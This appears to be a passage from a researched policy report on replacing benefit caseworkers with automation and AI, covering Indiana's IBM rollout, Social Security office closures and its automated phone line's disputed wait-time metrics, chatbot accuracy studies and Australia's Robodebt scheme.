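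IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, leaving 59 automated counties and 33 that had kept their caseworkers. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the two groups, excluding the two most populous counties, which were too unlike the rest. For 18 years before the rollout, food-assistance enrolment had risen and fallen together in both groups. Without this comparison, the damage would have been easy to miss because the recession was pushing up claims everywhere.

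| Programme | How often recipients renew | Enrolment after one year, compared with other counties | Enrolment after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | 24% lower | No difference |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower (could be chance) |
| Medicaid | Usually every 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

Enrolment fell most in the programmes that required paperwork most often. Among people who received all three benefits before the change, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid hardly at all, so the difference isn't explained by TANF families being less able to cope. The falls were also larger in poorer counties.

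The six-year figures date from four years after the automated system ended, so some of the loss may have persisted without it. Wu and Meyer stress this persistence for Medicaid, but the evidence is fairly weak. When they accounted for whole groups of counties having switched together, the Medicaid effects were no longer statistically significant.

Different people dropped out at different stages. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties were poorer than those elsewhere, which suggests that better-off applicants had given up. But the people who left SNAP in those counties were also needier than those who left elsewhere. Their earlier incomes were 7.9% lower, and they were 5.1% more likely to have a disability. Wu and Meyer argue that people with other options abandon a difficult application, while those who depend on a benefit stay until they can't get through a renewal. A government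 that looked only at the average recipient would have thought the system was directing help slightly better than before.

Some of the people who dropped off the rolls were probably not entitled to benefits. The share of Indiana's SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and reducing fraud had been one of the project's aims. The study can't show how many entitled people missed out on benefits.

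Indiana ended the contract in December 2009, after IBM tried to correct the problems. The state moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave claimants more chances to meet a caseworker, while keeping some of the new technology. The episode is strong evidence against the system Indiana built but weaker evidence against removing caseworkers in general, because claimants also faced undertrained operators, unanswered calls, lost documents and a harsher attitude to mistakes. A well-run call centre would presumably have done less harm.

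### When the nearest Social Security office closes

The second experiment separates the effect of losing local help from most of those other failures. The US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices between 2000 and the mid-2010s. Field-office staff help people apply for disability benefits and collect their records, but other officials decide whether an applicant is ill enough to qualify. After a closure, people could still phone or travel to another office.

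In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Areas with no closures were a poor comparison because the agency tended to close offices in places with fewer people and fewer applications. But the timing of the closures seemed more or less random.

Applications fell by 10% and awards by 16%, and neither had recovered two years later. Each postcode area lost an average of 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, which suggests that roughly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with little more than half normally. Some of the lost awards may instead have belonged to people who still applied but sent in weaker evidence because the closure left them with less help.

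Applications fell least at the two extremes, by 3.3% among people whose conditions were so severe that the agency expected no improvement and by 4.8% among those it would have refused. The largest fall, 34%, was among people whom the agency would refuse at first but accept on appeal. (Deshpande and Li read changes in logarithms as percentages, which exaggerates large falls, so this one is nearer 29%.) Having somebody who knows which medical records to send presumably matters most in these claims.

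Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. They fell twice as much for mental conditions as for problems such as back pain. The fall was 5% among the over-50s and 13% among younger adults, which suggests that older people don't always lose most, though these figures don't cover pensioners.

Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to longer drives. They attribute 54% to crowding at the remaining offices, where waits rose by about a third, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Awards fell by 9% even in neighbouring areas whose own office had stayed open. A government that closes an office but keeps enough staff to answer calls and process claims promptly might therefore avoid much of the loss.

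Online applications rose by 14% after an office closed, though from a low base, and made up for some of the lost applications. The disability programme that accepted online claims lost 7% of its applications, while the one for adults on low incomes, which didn't accept them at the time, lost 14%. The first programme's applicants were also better off, so its smaller loss can't be credited entirely to online claims.

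Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar they saved. But if only the most severely disabled people ought to receive disability benefits, the closures did more good than harm.

Studies in other countries found mixed results. British Columbia halved its welfare offices, from 128 to 64, between 1999 and 2014. Hicks found that a closure reduced the local welfare caseload by 11.5%, with larger falls in rural areas and among people who had never claimed before. The disability caseload fell by only 1.6%, which could be chance. Dahan and Tarshish's *The unexpected impact of geographic access on take-up of social benefits* found that opening and closing offices in Israel between 1993 and 2021 had no significant effect on take-up, even for benefits that people had to apply for. The effect of a closure probably depends on how much help claimants need and where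 else they can get it.

### Information or help with the form

A chatbot can tell people what they are entitled to, but two large French experiments suggest that ignorance usually isn't what stops them from claiming. *Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment, which followed 60,000 jobseekers who received little or no unemployment benefit. Half, chosen at random, were invited to meet a social worker, in person or by telephone, who would check their eligibility for 15 benefits and help them apply. Attending the meeting made people 29% more likely to start receiving a new benefit within six months.

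A year earlier, the researchers had emailed similar jobseekers a link to an online simulator that calculated each person's entitlements. Two-thirds clicked on it and 18% completed a simulation straight away, but the effect on take-up was small and could have been due to chance.

The meetings worked for benefits run by the social worker's own agency, especially those with complicated forms. They had no effect on health benefits, which the social worker also explained but people had to apply for elsewhere. So the help with applying seems to have mattered more than the explanation. However, the two experiments took place a year apart and were not a direct comparison. Some people may also have trusted a person more than a website.

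Personal help isn't always worth its cost. Linos, Lasky-Fink and coauthors ran four experiments with more than half a million Californian households that risked missing tax credits and stimulus payments. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, more expensive outreach did not necessarily work better than simple messages. A reminder may be enough when the remaining steps are easy.

### Chatbots compared with real officials

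The human service that a chatbot might replace can be very poor. In 2025, auditors phoned Canada's tax agency with general questions. Staff accurately answered only 17% of those about individual taxes and 54% of those about business taxes or benefits, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*. The average wait in the previous year was 31 minutes. Staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, was right 33% of the time, the auditor general told reporters, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. Charlie follows fixed rules and doesn't use generative AI, so a modern chatbot could well do better.

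The most careful test of newer AI in this field involved caseworkers, not claimants. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Those working alone got 49% right. Others saw chatbot-style suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised scores by 27 percentage points, while those that were 53% to 73% accurate raised them by 8.

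The caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions and rejected correct ones, both of which people reviewing AI tend to do. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. On the hardest, they rejected enough good advice that they got only 65% right even when every suggestion was correct, though that was still three times their unaided score of 22%. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers answered 85% of the questions correctly, and suggestions of about that accuracy brought caseworkers to 73%. The gains are large, but the experiment measured the accuracy of advice and didn't follow any claims.

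The chatbot's makers also tried it in ordinary work for 14 weeks, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. According to *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, about 65% of the caseworkers used it, and use declined over time. The evidence on whether it made their jobs easier was inconclusive. Its answers were written two to four school years above the recommended reading level, which is a smaller problem when a caseworker can put them in plainer words.

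There is much less evidence about chatbots that deal with claimants directly. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models help people with SNAP, and the best model scored about 77% in October 2026. Researchers at Rutgers University's New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found that some states' SNAP chatbots struggled with complicated eligibility questions and were inconsistent in Spanish. Agencies mostly count contacts. Route Fifty's *Does anyone answer New York's unemployment hotline?* (2025) reports that in one week of June 2025, 42,400 people called the state's unemployment line, about 15,200 spoke to a person and more than 36,200 used an automated agent. At least 9,000 must therefore have used both. These figures don't show how many callers got what they needed.

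No published trial seems to measure whether a conversational chatbot helps more eligible people get their benefits, or what happens to older, disabled or offline people when it replaces staff. Even so, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that Florida's legislature has budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility.

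The French evidence suggests that a chatbot that only explains the rules, as GOV.UK Chat does, would probably do little for take-up. An AI agent that filled in the form, spotted the missing bank statement and submitted everything would come much closer to the help the social worker gave. Such agents are the best reason to think that modern AI could avoid a repeat of Indiana. Propel has tested them on SNAP applications, though not with real applicants, and warns that careless use could flood offices with millions of poor-quality applications. Even a good agent couldn't have helped the woman in hospital unless the state had allowed it to postpone her interview.

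Another approach is to keep caseworkers and give them AI tools. Code for America, a technology charity, is developing such tools with Anthropic to help SNAP caseworkers decide claims faster and more accurately, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

### People whom offices already fail

Local offices never served everyone well. Indiana's lawsuit also describes a deaf claimant whose benefits came late because IBM's system required a telephone interview. A text chatbot would have suited the claimant better than a call centre.

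Translation is probably the clearest gain from AI. SNAP websites rarely offer help in Spanish, according to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information. Tech Brew (2024) reports that New Jersey used generative AI to improve the Spanish version of its unemployment application, and that an employee always oversaw the translation. In the Los Angeles pilot, caseworkers also improved the chatbot's translations by adapting them to a client's language and culture.

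Chatbots also work at night. GiveDirectly's *The Robots Work at Night*, which describes a charity's pilot in Rwanda, points out that people who spend the day farming or running a market stall can get answers once their children are asleep. Some people may also find it easier to ask a machine about benefits because they are ashamed to ask an official. This is plausible but largely untested. In the French experiment, a leaflet meant to reduce stigma made no difference, though few recipients seem to have remembered it.

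Consistency may matter as much as privacy. SNAP applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently and hoped that AI could explain how the rules applied to their situation.

People's stated preferences probably depend on whether they are thinking about opening hours or a stopped benefit, so their behaviour is a better guide. In France, 21% of the jobseekers invited to a meeting had one, and 18% of those sent the simulator completed it. Neither was clearly more popular, and most people did not use what they were offered. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised the chance of receiving income support by 19 percentage points among those who stayed away, compared with 7 points among those who came. The people with the most to gain were the least likely to turn up, and a chatbot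 that only responds to questions may miss them as well.

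## What an automated telephone line delivers: US Social Security, 2025 to 2026

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people. Anyone who calls its national number now speaks to an automated system first. Auditors have examined the line's records, so there is unusually good evidence on how long callers waited and how many gave up, but much less on whether callers got what they needed.

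### Following a call

Callers first say why they are calling, and software interprets the answer. A chatbot can respond to 74 common questions. Other automated services let callers check a claim, confirm their benefits, replace a Medicare card or request a form, generally at any hour. Callers can instead ask for an employee between 8 am and 7 pm on weekdays.

If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to ring back while the caller keeps their place in the queue. It tries three times. The agency cancels any callback its staff haven't made by the end of the day, so those callers have to start again. When every queue is full, a message tells callers to try later, and the call ends.

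This process uses AI mainly for speech recognition and the chatbot. The queue, the callback and the busy message are ordinary call technology. Routing can combine AI and ordinary technology, as when software recognises the words "lost card" and a fixed rule then chooses the queue.

The agency moved to a new telephone platform in August 2024. The old one began turning callers away when about 12,000 calls were waiting, while some queues on the new one can hold 40,000. The larger capacity did not require AI. It means that fewer callers get a busy message, but more of them wait a long time.

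### The agency's case

The agency's main measure is the average speed of answer, roughly how long a caller holds before an employee picks up. It fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's announcement. The agency said that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls, and that nobody heard a busy message in the last six months of the fiscal year.

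The size of the improvement depends on the starting point, which the agency has changed several times. In May 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) compared its latest figure with 42 minutes, the average for the worst month of fiscal 2024. In August the Social Security Administration (2026) compared the 0.6-minute average for July 2026, a single good month, with 34 minutes. The October comparison of two full years is the fairest of the three.

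Even that comparison leaves out some changes in the average. It was already down to 12 minutes in September 2024, just after the new platform arrived. It rose to 30 minutes in January 2025, when a new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries set off a surge of calls, and then fell again.

Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures and asked its inspector general, who audits the agency from within, to check them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General published its findings that December in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors recalculated the fiscal 2025 figures from the telephone data, found them accurate, and concluded that the service had improved. The agency welcomed the findings in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) and said that the "average wait time" had fallen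 from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. But those figures are the average speed of answer, not the time people waited to speak to someone.

### How one set of calls gives a short or a long wait

The average speed of answer counts a caller who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. It leaves out everyone who gives up or hears the busy message. The measured wait starts only when the caller asks for an employee, so it also excludes the time spent talking to the automated system, which averaged 2.6 minutes between May and September 2025.

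Suppose ten people call and want to speak to an employee. Two hold for 20 minutes and get through. Five accept a callback, which comes after an hour. Two hang up after 25 minutes, and one hears the busy message.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | (2 × 20 + 5 × 0) / 7 | 6 minutes |
| Average for those who held and got through | (2 × 20) / 2 | 20 minutes |
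| Average time to reach an employee | (2 × 20 + 5 × 60) / 7 | 49 minutes |
| Share who never reached anyone | 3 / 10 | 30% |

All four results are correct. An agency that publishes only the first one gives callers a poor idea of what to expect.

In fiscal 2025, Social Security employees called back 23.8 million callers and answered 9.3 million who had stayed on hold. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that callers waited an average of 109 minutes for a callback and 59 minutes on hold. Across both groups, the average wait to reach an employee was about an hour and a half, while the average speed of answer for the year was about 15 minutes.

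Waiting for a callback is better than spending an hour on hold, since people can cook or work in the meantime, so the agency has a reasonable case for reporting the two kinds of waiting separately. But the wait still matters to a person who needs an answer before a landlord's office closes, and someone whose job doesn't allow personal calls may miss all three callback attempts.

The Washington Post later reported that a draft of the audit included a "total wait time" of between 46 minutes and more than two hours. Common Dreams' *Now We Know Why Trump Fired the Inspector General at Social Security* quotes the Post's account that this figure disappeared from the draft after the agency reviewed it. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* adds that the Post had seen the file's version history. Common Dreams and The New Republic are hostile to the administration,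 but the published audit contains enough data to reconstruct the missing figure.

| Average in minutes | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of answer | 30 | 7 |
| Hold time for callers who stayed on the line | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 152 | 62 |
| Time to reach an employee by either route (estimate) | 137 | 46 |

The estimate works backwards from the first two rows. In September, an overall average of 7 minutes and a hold time of 19 minutes mean about 37% of the callers who got through had waited on hold. The other 63% waited 62 minutes on average for a callback, so the average for everyone who got through was about 46 minutes. The results for the best and worst months match the range the Post reported.

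The fuller measure, the time to reach an employee, also fell by about two-thirds between January and September. The agency could have published that and still claimed success, but in July 2025 it instead removed several figures from its website, including callback waits. Nextgov reports that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers the aim was to avoid discouraging people from calling.

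Without those figures, the 0.6-minute average for July 2026 is hard to interpret. Employees may have answered nearly everyone in about half a minute, but the average would be the same if nine in ten callers had accepted callbacks and the rest had held for six minutes.

### The 25 million calls that ended without service

The line received 93.5 million calls in fiscal 2025. Automation handled 37% of them and employees 35%. About 25 million calls ended without service because the caller gave up, the callback failed or the queues were full. *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* (Foster, 2026) reports that the inspector general repeated this count on 6 November 2026 in a report on the agency's main management problems. The figure covers fiscal 2025, so it isn't evidence about the service in 2026.

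The 25 million figure counts calls rather than people. Someone who gave up four times and then got through adds four to the total, and others may have found their answer online. The number of people who never got help must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the line received 48.3 million calls and served 36.0 million, according to a table the Social Security Administration prepared for Senator Collins. The remaining 12.2 million calls, about a quarter of the total, were not served. That share is only slightly below the one for fiscal 2025. The agency reported much shorter waits after April, so the share has probably fallen since then.

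The agency's count of calls served is also uncertain. Until April 2025 it counted each response the automated system gave, so a caller who asked about a lost card and then about office hours counted twice. Automated calls averaged 3.5 million a month before the correction and 2.0 million after it. Only part of that drop came from fewer people calling. The agency says it served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025, but that figure may therefore be too high.

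### Automation or more people on the phones?

The agency cut its staff while it was automating the line. In March 2025, its leaders set a goal of cutting 7,000 employees. It lost more than 7,500 in the Trump administration's first 12 months, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cuts. The national line's staff fell from about 4,670 in October 2024 to 4,050 the following June.

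From July 2025 the agency made about 1,000 field-office employees available each day to answer national calls. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, although the line served slightly more callers. The number of staff on the line had grown by 24%, and, as in the invented benefits office, a fairly small change in staffing can make a large difference to a queue. Foster reports that the agency told the inspector general it had reassigned nearly 2,600 employees to support the line in fiscal 2026.

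Automation probably explains more of the earlier improvement. Between January and May 2025, the average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes to 12, even though the number of employees on the line fell by 9%. Automation doesn't explain all of it, because the surge of calls was also passing. In March, an average of 29% of calls for an employee also got a busy message, which shortened the queue for everyone else.

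It is also unclear how much automation grew. The auditors say it handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024, but the table for Senator Collins implies nearly a million. The growth to about 2 million could therefore be sevenfold or only double.

Automation seems to have stopped growing after the counting changed. It handled about 2.0 million calls a month from May to September 2025 and 1.9 million a month from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those last seven months, employees served 31% more callers than a year earlier, and the line received 18% fewer calls. The further improvement in early 2026 therefore seems to be due more to additional staff and lower demand than to AI.

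Losses on local offices' lines offset part of the gain on the national line. Employees answered 5.4 million more national calls in those seven months than a year before, but 3.6 million fewer calls to local offices, where automation answered 4.3 million more. Across both, employees answered about 5% more calls. People who call a local office may have a case its staff already know, so a national call handler isn't always a good substitute.

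The line would still struggle without automation. Employees handled 63% of the calls the line served between October and April, which is roughly the share it could handle without automation. That share could be higher because automated calls tend to be simple and some of the automation is an ordinary menu. But the shortage would be much worse if the system failed after the agency had sent its 2,600 reassigned employees back to their old jobs.

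### What happened to the other work

The auditors did not examine whether field offices suffered when their employees answered national calls. Waits at the counter fell from 23 minutes to 21 over the year to April 2026. This suggests that the offices coped, though they also had fewer visitors and far more appointments. The agency has also put employees who normally process benefits on the phones after only hours of training, according to a summary of Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones*. Staff warned that this could delay payments, but the number of items waiting at the processing centres fell from 6.2 million to 4.9 million in the year to April.

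The disability backlog is more worrying. First-time claims awaiting a decision rose from 853,000 in a June 2026 update to 911,000 at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). The September figure was about 26,000 higher than a year earlier but well below the 2024 peak of nearly 1.3 million. First decisions took 185 days on average, 24 fewer than a year before. The number of people waiting for an appeal hearing also rose, from 281,000 to 358,000.

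Moving staff to the telephones is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in first-time claims, because separate state offices decide them. Foster reports that those offices lost 10.4% of their disability examiners in fiscal 2026. They hired 331 and lost 609. Claimants can learn from an automated line that their claim is still undecided, but an examiner has to decide it.

A smaller backlog isn't always an improvement, because it can shrink when officials work faster or when fewer people manage to apply. Fewer people managed to apply in the areas that lost their Social Security offices.

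### What claimants' representatives reported

Katie Savin, Callie Freitag and Matthew Borus interviewed 52 lawyers, social workers and other representatives who help people claim disability benefits, from 32 organisations that together assist more than 8,000 people a year. The representatives said that getting benefits had become harder in 2025, and named changes to the telephone system as one of five main reasons. DREDF (2026), a disability-rights organisation, published the study with the American Association of People with Disabilities.

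Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026) reports that some people said the automated system often misunderstood callers, including those who could speak clearly. In Truthout's *DOGE Attacks on Social Security Have Left Millions in the Lurch* (2026), Borus said that calls often went to a different field office, which made it hard to resolve a problem with a particular case.

The researchers explained in a presentation for Justice in Aging that they chose representatives because these people deal with the agency constantly and can compare one year with another. A claimant may ring only once. But people who need a lawyer tend to have difficult claims, so their experience is weak evidence of what happens to a pensioner who wants a replacement card. The researchers also studied only disability benefits and did not choose a random sample. Most of the changes they describe date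 from 2025, before waits were at their shortest. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common the problems are.

An agency spokesperson called the study "biased" and pointed to the smaller disability backlog and more than 100 million online accounts. The charge has some basis, since organisations that campaign for disabled people published the study. But neither figure rebuts the complaint about the telephones, because a person with an online account can still be unable to make the voice system understand them.

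*Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a later survey of representatives, suggests that faster answers have not solved the problem. A respondent from Vermont says that waits may be falling, but that clients now reach employees from other offices who can't help them. The agency told the auditors that employees on the national line don't transfer callers to one another. So a caller who reaches the wrong person may have to call again, even though the agency answered quickly and can count the call as served. A legal right to speak to a person would help this caller only if that person could act on the case.

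Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities accepts that technology and extra phone staff may have improved parts of the service. But in The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026), she doubts that overall conditions have improved as much as the commissioner claims. The evidence supports her distinction, because people are reaching employees sooner but there is little to show whether they get better help.

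### Measuring whether callers' problems were solved

The agency's closest measure of results is a post-call survey, which only callers who spoke to an employee could take. In fiscal 2025, 87% of respondents said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. People who dealt only with the automated system could leave comments through the agency's website, but those who called because they don't use the internet were unlikely to do so.

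Suppose a widow calls about a missing payment. The chatbot explains the payment calendar and she hangs up. She calls again the next day and gets the same answer. On the third day she reaches an employee, who finds that the agency has an old bank account number and corrects it. The agency could count three callers served, two of them by automation, although the same woman made all three calls and the chatbot didn't solve her problem.

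The agency could measure the service better by tracking each person's case rather than individual calls. It could link repeat calls about the same matter and report the share of people whose problem it had settled within two weeks. For many requests, its records would show whether it had sent the card, corrected the account or recorded the missing document. It could also survey a sample of people who used only the automated system or gave up. Testers could call with questions whose answers they already knew, as Canada's auditors did.

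Waiting times would still matter, but the agency should count them from the first ring until the caller reaches someone who can act, including any wait for a callback. Besides the average, it should publish the median, which it did not have in fiscal 2025, and the wait for the tenth of callers who wait longest. Separate results for disabled people and for those who speak little English would show whether the voice system was failing the callers least able to go online.

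The agency could measure the automated system's effect by sending a small random share of callers straight to an employee and comparing them with callers who reached the automated system first. If the same share of each group had their payment corrected within two weeks, the system would be saving employees' time without leaving callers worse off. A lower share in the automated group would mean that some callers counted as "served" had gone away without help.

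## What the state loses when fewer officials know, judge and object

An employee who corrects a widow's old bank account number also learns that the agency's records can go out of date without anyone noticing. Officials who deal with the public also decide how general rules fit particular people, see when a policy is going wrong, and can refuse to carry out an unlawful order or report it. A government that replaces them with software could lose this knowledge, judgment and ability to object, even if the software handles most cases well.

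### Who decides how a rule applies

In his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that frontline officials make policy as well as carry it out. Legislators write general rules, such as a requirement that claimants make "reasonable efforts" to find work. A caseworker then has to decide whether three applications a week are enough for a man with no car. Together, caseworkers' decisions become the policy that claimants experience.

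Lipsky didn't think officials always used this power well. They have too many clients and too little time, so they take shortcuts, such as concentrating on people who are easy to help. He explains why somebody must have discretion, but he doesn't prove that frontline officials are the best people to have it.

In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described how computers had moved this power. Officials once decided cases from paper files. Later they filled in screens that limited the answers they could give. In Dutch student grants and traffic fines, software had come to decide routine cases from start to finish, which left discretion with the people who turned the law into code. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), crediting the legal scholar Ari Waldman, make a similar point in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, that AI may move human judgement to the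 design stage, and from experts in fields such as healthcare to experts in coding.

Suppose an agency has 200 caseworkers who each decide 50 claims a week, and it replaces them with one program. A caseworker who misreads a rule can get 50 claims wrong in a week, while the same mistake by the program's designer can make all 10,000 wrong in the same way. But the designer's mistake is easier to correct, since the agency can change one program faster than it can retrain 200 people. The program also gives claimants with the same circumstances the same answer, which caseworkers often don't. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment, as when American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

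Bovens and Zouridis wrote about programs whose designers had to choose a rule. An agency that uses a language model may instead instruct it to judge whether a claimant's efforts were reasonable. Then neither a caseworker nor a designer has decided how many applications are enough, and possibly nobody can defend the standard to a claimant.

### How officials find out what is going wrong

A count of claims decided leaves out some of the useful work caseworkers do. For example, a caseworker who refuses claims from four cleaners in a month because they have no payslips may guess that a local employer has stopped issuing them. She mentions it to a colleague who has seen two more cases, and their manager asks head office to accept bank statements instead.

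An essay in Social Europe argues that a ministry or court consists largely of accumulated judgement, held in people and their relationships. Much of it is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. An experienced official may know which line in a budget hides a real problem. According to the essay, AI makes such knowledge easy to lose because public bodies mostly measure their output, and AI keeps output up. Managers first cut the junior posts where people learn to judge, since AI can most easily match that work.

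The essay doesn't describe a public body that has lost its judgement in this way, so its claim is a forecast, though the mechanism is plausible. Its point about measurement has better support, since the US Social Security Administration could report excellent answering times without knowing whether callers' problems had been solved.

Yao argues that an agency can lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair its decisions even if its AI is accurate and its specialists keep their skills, and calls this loss "capacity dissolution". An applicant might receive a clear and correct decision but find nobody who can explain why the rule is the way it is. This harms the agency as well as the applicant, because officials who can't discuss the reasons for a rule are unlikely to learn from an objection to it.

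Software can also search thousands of complaints for a common cause and find problems that caseworkers miss. Complaints reveal little about people who never complained, though caseworkers have difficulty learning about them too. Whether software or caseworkers find the problems, a manager still has to want to know about them.

### Refusing, delaying and reporting

Officials in the United States have several reasons to resist an unlawful order from the president. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration could prosecute those who obey, and officials have their own moral and political commitments (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*). They can also talk to Congress or the press. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up.

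Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who declined to report a computer's false warning of American missiles to his superiors.

These cases show that individual objectors can matter a great deal, but not how often officials object, since orders that everyone quietly obeyed are much harder to find. At My Lai, soldiers carried out the killings before anyone exposed them.

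Delay is a less dramatic form of resistance and probably a more common one. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls President Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders in the White House and find that nothing happened. Civil servants can work slowly on a directive or interpret it narrowly, but they can do this to a good policy as easily as to an unlawful one. The Pentagon staff who delayed removing Claude seem to have wanted to keep a useful tool. Voters who elect a government to change something can fairly complain if officials quietly prevent it.

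### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen to officials' discretion, knowledge and objections when a government automates a decision. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used simple data-matching and arithmetic, not AI. A royal commission, which is a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The program took a person's income over a longer period, often a year, from tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose, with invented rates, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A student claims it for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works the other 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 each and doesn't claim. Her income for the year is A$26,000,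 which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$975 |
| Benefit she received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of A$5,525. Averaging is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, wrote in The Conversation that many people outside standard full-time work were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

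Before Robodebt, officials used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the average was realistic, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). An official looking at the student's file could have asked her when she earned the money, or asked her employer for payslips. Robodebt removed that check and went straight from a data mismatch to demanding an explanation. If the person didn't give one, the program could treat the averaged income as real.

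Under the Robodebt scheme, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. Collecting the evidence took enormous and often impossible effort, according to The Canberra Times. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme covered supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed a payslip from a café that had closed five years earlier.

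It was also hard to reach anyone who could help. The government had expected almost all the reviews to take place online, and early letters left out the number of the dedicated helpline. The online system failed badly, so the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. In 2018 it brought in agency workers as well. In The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, a former employee of Centrelink, the benefits service, says that staff were not trained to review the averaged decisions. The department therefore still had to pay for human contact, and some of it came from people with little experience. This was one reason the scheme could never have produced the savings that ministers had promised.

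### What became of the warnings

Frontline staff saw the fault early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in 2017 after her warnings had no effect. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission later called her "absolutely correct". The former employee quoted by The QLDR says that whenever staff raised concerns, their superiors told them the system was "working as intended".

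Other staff told the commission anonymously that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal, according to *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023). They said this years later, when everyone knew the scheme was unlawful, so their accounts are weaker evidence of what people understood at the time. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that some staff felt silenced and left the public service.

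More senior officials had better evidence but acted on it less. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated by hand. Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law. | Human Services kept developing the scheme. |
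| January 2015 | Social Services objected and said the plan needed new legislation. | Human Services deleted the references to averaging from a briefing for the minister. A later proposal told Cabinet that the way of assessing income would not change. |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. | Social Services withheld the 2014 advice. It later sent it with a new, incorrect opinion and a false explanation. |
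| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was too weak a basis for a debt. | Human Services did not appeal, and carried on. |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants from PwC had almost finished a critical report. | The head of Human Services decided that they should not deliver it. |
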